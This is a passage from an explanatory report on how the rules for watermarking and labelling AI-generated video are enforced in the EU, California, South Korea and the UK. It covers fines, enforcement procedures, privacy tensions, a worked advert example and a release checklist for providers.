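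Coordination between countries also started late. Each state needs a single point of contact for the other states and the Commission, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of the 27 states on the Commission's list in March. That list, in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, showed three of the eight as awaiting a final national decision. Some countries have probably caught up since. Poland's law passed the lower house in June, and the Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* page describes a German contact point, although the German law was still before parliament at the June count.

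The duty to label applies even where there is no authority to enforce it. A Danish advertiser has had to label deepfakes since August like any other, but is much less likely to be penalised for ignoring the rule.

### How an EU case starts

An authority can open a case on its own initiative or after a complaint, which anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may file. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* accepts complaints about systems that the AI Office supervises, and complaints about other systems go to a national authority.

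PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes this tool and two others. One is for companies that build on someone else's general-purpose model and covers the model maker's duties, so it is of little use for reporting a missing mark. The other, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lets people with a professional connection to a provider report anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

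Insiders are more useful for checking watermarks than for checking visible labels. Any viewer can see that a label is missing, but a missing watermark in a reposted clip proves little, because editing or reposting may have removed it. An engineer at the company knows whether anyone ever switched the watermark on. An outsider's best evidence is a new clip, downloaded directly from the service and checked with the provider's own tool before anyone has edited it.

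### What the AI Office can order

A case at the AI Office could go through these stages:

1. The AI Office asks for information. A company may decline a simple request, but if it answers, the answer must be correct. If the AI Office makes the request by formal decision, the company has to reply.
2. If it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it can open an investigation. It can order the company to explain its system, provide access to it and keep relevant data. Inspectors can enter business premises, copy records and question staff.
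3. The company can offer commitments, such as adding a second layer of marking by a certain date. The AI Office can make them binding and close the case, and can reopen it if the company breaks them.
4. Otherwise, the AI Office sends its preliminary findings, hears the company's defence and decides. It can order the company to comply within a reasonable period and fine it.

The AI Office can also restrict a system or withdraw it from the market after notifying the relevant national authorities. That would be a drastic response to a weak watermark, but plausible if the maker of a popular generator refused to add any marks to its output.

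Inspectors may only enter premises in the Union, so they could not visit the Manchester company's office. They could still demand remote access to the generator and the detector, and the AI Office could impose a daily penalty if the company refused.

Some of the procedure is unfinished. Draft rules on access to the case file and on time limits were still open for comment in November, when the Future of Life Institute published its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*. The amended Act already gives the AI Office five years to penalise a breach, counted from the day it occurs or, if it continues, from the day it ends, so a provider that leaves its output unmarked this winter could still be penalised in 2031.

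National authorities have comparable powers under EU product law and their own procedures. They can monitor a system remotely, demand documents, data sets and source code, and require corrections.

### The evidence a company needs

Authorities judge a signatory of the Code of Practice mainly by its test results and the other records the Code requires. They may count compliance with the Code in the signatory's favour when they set a fine. A company that opts out of a section of the Code loses these advantages for that section, according to the European Commission.

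A company that has not signed the Code should do a gap analysis comparing its own methods with the Code's measures. Authorities may also ask deployers that have not signed how they label their videos.

Suppose the Madrid studio has not signed the Code and uses a watermark but no signed metadata. In its gap analysis, the studio would have to acknowledge that the Code requires both. It would then need test results showing that its watermark survives compression and cropping about as well as two layers would, and a way for other companies' software to detect the watermark. If it had neither, the gap analysis would amount to a written admission that it falls short. The studio should do the analysis early, while it can still buy the missing layer.

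A provider should be able to explain why any type of clip leaves its service unmarked, whether or not it has signed. "The tool only stabilised the picture" is a good explanation if the provider can show that it is true.

### How large an EU fine can be

The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. The July amendments extended the lower cap to "small mid-caps", according to the amended article published by the Future of Life Institute. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as companies that are too big to count as medium-sized but have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

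| Company | Turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| Large | €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| Small mid-cap | €120 million | €3.6 million | €3.6 million |
| Small or medium-sized | €20 million | €600,000 | €600,000 |

The company in the second row faces the largest maximum fine relative to its size, since €15 million is 7.5 per cent of its turnover. The percentage becomes the higher figure only when turnover exceeds €500 million. If a company outgrows the small mid-cap category, its maximum fine can rise from about €4.5 million to €15 million in a single year. Jarovsky points out that small mid-caps get no such relief under the ban on intimate imagery, where they face the higher of the two figures.

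Misleading the authority is a separate offence, with a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover. The same rule as before determines whether the higher or lower amount applies. For the company with €2 billion in turnover, the maximum is €20 million, a third of the maximum for having no marks.

To make a company obey an order, the AI Office can add a penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. The maximum is about €274,000 a day for a company with annual turnover of €2 billion and €2,740 for one with €20 million. The AI Office can also recover the cost of its investigation.

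These are all maximums. The authority has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate and how far the company cooperated. National rules may also allow a warning instead of a fine. A provider whose watermark stopped working after a software update, and that fixed it within days, should expect to pay far less than the maximum, if anything.

### California's daily penalty

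California has no equivalent of the AI Office. To enforce the AI Transparency Act, the Attorney General or certain other government lawyers must bring a civil action, in which they can seek penalties, a court order to comply and their legal costs. Private individuals cannot sue under it, so a singer who appears in an unmarked clip would have to rely on another law or persuade the state to act.

According to Morgan Lewis, the penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If the Manchester company released videos without a latent disclosure for 30 days, it would owe $150,000. If it also had no verification tool during that time, the state could argue that it had broken two duties each day and owed $300,000.

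A more aggressive lawyer might count every unmarked video as a violation. At 1,000 videos a day, the same 30 days would then cost $150 million. The rule about days would add little under that reading, but the words "per violation" do not clearly exclude it. The likely penalty for a single failure is therefore $150,000, though that is not a guaranteed maximum.

If the penalty accrues daily, a full year without marks costs about $1.8 million. This could ruin the Madrid studio but would be negligible for the largest technology companies, for which a court order matters more. The penalty may not apply to sites that host models for download. Morgan Lewis lists providers, large platforms and device makers as liable, but not these sites, even though they have duties from January.

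The state can gather much of its evidence without the provider's help, by generating a video and uploading it to the provider's tool. A provider that blames technical limits will need test results to support that claim. It should also record when it learned that a licensee had removed the disclosure and when it responded, because the Act sets both deadlines in hours. The provider's report about an uncooperative licensee could start a case.

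### South Korea's orders and deferred fines

In South Korea, the Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate when it suspects a breach of the labelling duties or receives a report of one. It can demand documents, send officials to the company, and order the company to correct the breach or suspend the conduct. A company's simplest defence is to show that its service follows the ministry's transparency guidelines, for instance with a copy of the sign-up notice and exported clips that carry the logo.

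Article 43 of the AI Basic Act allows fines of up to 30 million won for three failures: not giving users advance notice, not appointing a required domestic representative, and disobeying an order to stop or correct something. Leaving a label off a realistic video is not one of them, so if the Manchester company forgot the logo on the flood clip from Busan, the ministry could fine it only if it disobeyed an order to add one. The maximum fine equals only four days of penalties in California.

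For now, the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines. The International Trade Administration describes a grace period of at least one year, with exceptions for serious social harm such as loss of life or human rights violations. A fake flood warning that caused a fatal crush in a metro station, for example, might fall under these exceptions.

The duties have applied since January 2026, and only the penalties are on hold, until at least 22 January 2027. The ministry can extend that period, but companies should not plan on an extension unless it announces one.

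### Enforcement so far

The EU enforcement reported so far concerns parts of the AI Act other than its labelling rules. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission sent information requests about safety, security and copyright to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, reports that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, but it mentions no case about a missing mark or label.

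This is not surprising, because on 24 November providers of older systems still had eight days left to add marks, and several countries had nobody to enforce the labelling rules. But regulators have not forgotten the transparency rules, which were on the agenda when the European AI Board met on 17 September, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*. The AI Office must publish any decision that accepts commitments or finds a breach, but it does not have to announce when it opens an investigation, so the first marking case could begin without the public knowing.

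California's Attorney General would have had several possible first cases. Indicator and WITNESS found in August that seven of 13 companies had no dedicated public detection tool. A company that had no such tool from 2 August until the law changed on 30 September would owe up to $300,000 for those 60 days. In South Korea, a fine for an ordinary missing label is very unlikely before late January because of the grace period.

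## Designing one release process for all four jurisdictions

A provider that sells in all four jurisdictions can handle most of their differences by meeting the strictest rule on each point. This works well for marks and detection tools, which people notice only if they look for them, but less well for labels, because a logo that South Korea requires may annoy customers elsewhere.

| Question | European Union | California | South Korea | United Kingdom |
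|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a label compulsory? | Yes, on deepfakes | Not for providers; probably for adverts with synthetic performers from 1 January 2027 | Yes, on realistic video | No general duty |
| Who applies it? | The deployer | The advertiser, once that duty starts | The AI business operator | Nobody |
| What data must the mark carry? | Whether AI generated or altered the clip; the Code adds a signature and timestamp | Provider, system and version, time and date, unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the clip | No set fields | None |
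| Is a public detection tool compulsory? | Yes | Yes, and free for everyone | No | No |
| How does the law treat realistic fiction? | Label it, but less intrusively in evidently fictional works | Mark it like any other clip | Label it, but artistic works can use a notice that does not spoil them | Act only if it would mislead people |
| What happens after export? | The mark should survive ordinary edits, and new viewers should see the label | The mark should be extraordinarily difficult to remove; from January, large platforms may not knowingly strip standard data | A logo stays on realistic clips throughout playback, but users may crop it out | No general duty |

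### California's data fields and EU privacy advice

The European Commission advises providers not to process information about a clip's creator for marking or detection, because the mark should show how the clip was made, not who made it. California's compulsory fields do not conflict with this advice, since they do not include the user's name. The provider's name, the system's version and the "created or altered" field describe a company and its software.

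Very small providers are an exception. Because California abolished its user threshold, a volunteer who publishes a generator under their own name may have to put that name in every clip. The name is personal data, but it identifies the toolmaker, not necessarily the person who made the clip.

The unique identifier needs the most care. A new random number for each clip is safer than one built from the customer's account number, but only if the service doesn't keep a table that matches the numbers to accounts. Under EU data protection law, information that a company can link to a person is generally personal data for that company. A precise creation time raises a similar problem, because the service could compare it with its activity logs.

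A provider may still have a good reason to trace a clip, for instance when a victim reports a sexual deepfake. The Commission's advice concerns marking and detection, so a separate abuse log seems defensible if it has its own legal basis, strict access limits and a deletion date. The detection tool should not have access to the log.

The rules conflict more seriously over permanence. California law calls for a mark that is extraordinarily difficult to remove and for any linked web page to be permanent, whereas EU law often entitles people to have their data erased. No provider can recall every copy of a video, so the safest solution is to keep personal data out of both the watermark and the linked page.

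The European Commission's Code recommends storing personal information that a user asks to include, such as a film-maker's credit, in a separate part of the metadata. This also makes it easier to follow California's consent rule for detection tools.

Providers will probably still disagree about what counts as personal. In comments on the Code's second draft, WITNESS (2026) called the status of data in signed metadata "genuinely contested" and predicted inconsistent practice. The final Code encourages signatories to omit privacy-sensitive information, but its measure on metadata does not list which fields are privacy-sensitive.

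### One metadata record and one watermark

One signed metadata record and one watermark covering both the pictures and the sound can meet the marking rules in all four jurisdictions, but they cannot meet the labelling rules.

The record should be a C2PA manifest that holds the fields California requires and the EU's required statement that AI generated or altered the clip. The watermark should carry the same random identifier, so that a detector can still find the information on the linked web page if a platform strips the manifest.

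Some watermarks have no room for an identifier and show only that a particular company's AI was involved. If a provider uses one of these and the manifest is lost, most of the fields California requires are lost too. The provider could argue that nothing better was technically feasible, but that argument weakens once a competitor's watermark reliably carries an identifier.

The same two marks will satisfy Washington State's law when it takes effect in February. In South Korea, an exported cartoon also needs the notice at download, and a realistic clip needs the logo.

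A single detection tool can serve both the EU and California if it:

- is free for everyone, with no volume limit for newsrooms and researchers;
- accepts uploads and web links, and offers an API;
- shows which kind of mark it found and the information in it;
- deletes each file immediately after the check.

A service built on another company's model may depend on that company for much of this. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) warns that many such businesses will need technical help from their suppliers.

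### Labelling everything or labelling by location

Because of South Korea's rule on exported video, the provider has to decide whether to give everyone the Korean logo or only some users.

Suppose a service exports 1 million clips a month, of which 50,000 come from users in South Korea and 30,000 of those are realistic. If the service labels everything, it puts a logo on 970,000 clips that don't need one under the Korean rule. Some of those logos would be useful, because professional users in the EU have to label their deepfakes anyway. But many would appear on cartoons, private jokes and unfinished film footage. Customers who pay for footage without a logo may move to a competitor, and experiments suggest that labels make viewers doubt true claims.

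A system that labels every video is cheap to build. The provider has only one export process to test and does not need to know where users are, so it cannot leave the logo off a Korean user's clip by guessing their location wrong. Viewers also see the label when a clip is shared in another country. The provider's main cost is the revenue from customers it loses, which could be much larger than the engineering cost of a second version.

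Korean shopping sites have already found broad labelling rules hard to keep. 현 (2026) reports in *플랫폼 업계, 'AI 생성물 표시' 규제 적정선 찾기* that from 10 July Naver required sellers to disclose AI-made or AI-altered images and video in product listings, and banned them for goods such as medical devices and baby food. By late August it had replaced the ban with a disclosure duty, saying that restrictions on harmless edits could discourage sellers too much. Kakao exempts simple corrections and staged pictures of the real product. Most listings use still pictures and the explanation is Naver's own, so this is only modest evidence about video, but it suggests that a label on every minor edit would be hard to defend to customers.

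Labelling by location gives most customers clean clips but costs the provider more, because it has to estimate each user's country, handle travellers and VPN users, and test every version. If it missed 2 per cent of the realistic Korean exports in the example, 600 clips a month would be exported without the logo they need. The user's location is also a poor guide to where people will watch the clip, since someone in London can make a video for an audience in Seoul.

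A sensible compromise is to watermark every video and turn the label on by default for realistic exports. Users in South Korea, and anyone who said the clip was for a Korean audience, could not turn the label off. Other users could turn it off after a one-sentence reminder that publishing a deepfake professionally in the EU requires a label. Careless users would usually leave the label on, and the watermark would remain even when dishonest users turned the label off. If the software could not determine whether a clip was realistic, it should add the label.

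The provider should also make its country settings easy to change. Korean legislators proposed nine amendments to the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안.

### One advert in four cities

On 7 December 2026, an advertising agency in London uses a video service with 5 million monthly visitors to make a 20-second advert for a rucksack. In it, an invented woman on a realistic street points out the rucksack's pockets and recommends it for commuting, but does not claim to own one. The service is open to customers in all four jurisdictions, and the rucksack's maker has left all decisions about AI to the agency. The agency posts the advert on social media and shows it on railway station screens in Berlin, Los Angeles, Seoul and London until 10 January.

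The service's 5 million visitors make little difference now that California has no threshold, but a service that large cannot charge heavy users of its detection tool under the EU Code. The visitor count does not determine whether the service needs a representative in South Korea.

| City | What the service must do | What the agency must do | What nobody has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Mark the pictures and sound; let the public detect the marks | Label the clip so that every viewer can see it is AI-generated | Keep the label on copies that other people repost |
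| Los Angeles | Add California's data fields to the mark; offer a free verification tool | Nothing specific to AI in December; probably disclose the synthetic performer from 1 January | Tell station passengers in December that the woman is synthetic |
| Seoul | Tell the agency that the service uses generative AI; keep a logo on the exported clip, if the Korean Act covers this export | Show words such as "Virtual Person" near her for as long as she is on screen | Put the logo back if somebody crops it out |
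| London | Nothing under a general labelling rule | Make sure the advert does not mislead people; no automatic AI label | Mark or label the clip as AI-generated |

In Berlin, the agency needs the ordinary label because the European Commission interprets "deepfake" to include invented people, and the lighter rule for creative works does not apply to a straightforward product demonstration. Passengers may look up at any point, so the label should stay on screen for all 20 seconds. The agency's contract with the screen's operator should forbid cropping the label.

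Large advertising groups are already preparing for this. The European Commission lists 219 signatories to the Code's section on labels, including Dentsu and seven McCann offices in south-eastern Europe. The agency has to label the advert whether or not it signs the Code.

In Los Angeles, the law will probably change during the campaign. From 1 January, the agency is likely to need a clear notice that the performer is synthetic. Large social platforms must display provenance data from the same day, so the agency should check that its editing software has not removed the manifest containing it. People watching on a station screen will not see this data.

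Seoul is the hardest case for the service because it is unclear whether the AI Basic Act's reach over foreign companies extends to this export. The service could argue that Korean law doesn't require it to add a logo, since it delivered the clip to a user in London and the people in Seoul are only viewers. A regulator could reply that an advert on a Seoul station screen plainly affects the Korean market. If the agency has told the service that the advert will run in Seoul, the service should keep the logo on. If the agency hasn't, the service has no practical way of knowing that the clip will be shown there.

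In South Korea, the rules also depend on the product being advertised. The Korea Times' *Korea to ban ads on food, drugs, cosmetics featuring AI-generated experts* (2026) reports that a ban on such adverts began taking effect in stages on 27 November. If the agency dressed the woman as a dermatologist and had her recommend a face cream, it would have to change the advert once the ban covered cosmetics, even if the advert carried a "Virtual Person" notice. Businesses that break the ban face suspension of their operations, or of their advertising and sales.

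The agency can meet most of the labelling rules with one notice. The words "AI-generated virtual person", with "AI" in large capitals, could stay beside the woman throughout the clip. The agency would keep "AI" and translate the other words for Berlin and Seoul, which adds little work because it has to translate the script anyway. The same notice in English would prepare the Los Angeles version for January. If the service's own logo is also on the Korean version, the two should not overlap.

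Only the version shown on the London station screens can safely omit the notice, because people in the EU can see anything posted on a public social media account.

Whatever the label, the agency must not turn the script into a fake testimonial, for instance by having the woman say she has carried the rucksack for a year. It should also check that she does not happen to look like a real, identifiable person. The Commission points out that data protection law and image rights can apply if she does.

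### Release checklist

The service is responsible for steps 1 to 6 and the agency, or any other professional customer, for steps 7 and 8.

| Step | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|
| 1. List the places where people can use the service and decide its role in each | Staff use a summer 2026 guide that still gives California's old user threshold |
| 2. Decide whether each kind of output needs a mark | The service applies one country's list of minor edits everywhere |
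| 3. Write the signed metadata and watermark the pictures and sound | The soundtrack has no watermark, or the identifier contains an account number |
| 4. Add the label to realistic exports | The label appears in the app's player but not in the downloaded file |
| 5. Export a clip, post it, download it again and run the detector | Engineers test only the original file, before a platform has compressed it |
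| 6. Ask an outsider to use the public detection tool | It works only for images, requires needless personal details or cannot read clips made before an update |
| 7. Check the finished video in the place where people will watch it | A subtitle or platform button covers the label, or editing has removed the metadata |
| 8. Save the final file, the test results and the reason for any missing label, then recheck the rules before each new campaign | Nobody notices that a campaign approved in December continues under new rules in January |
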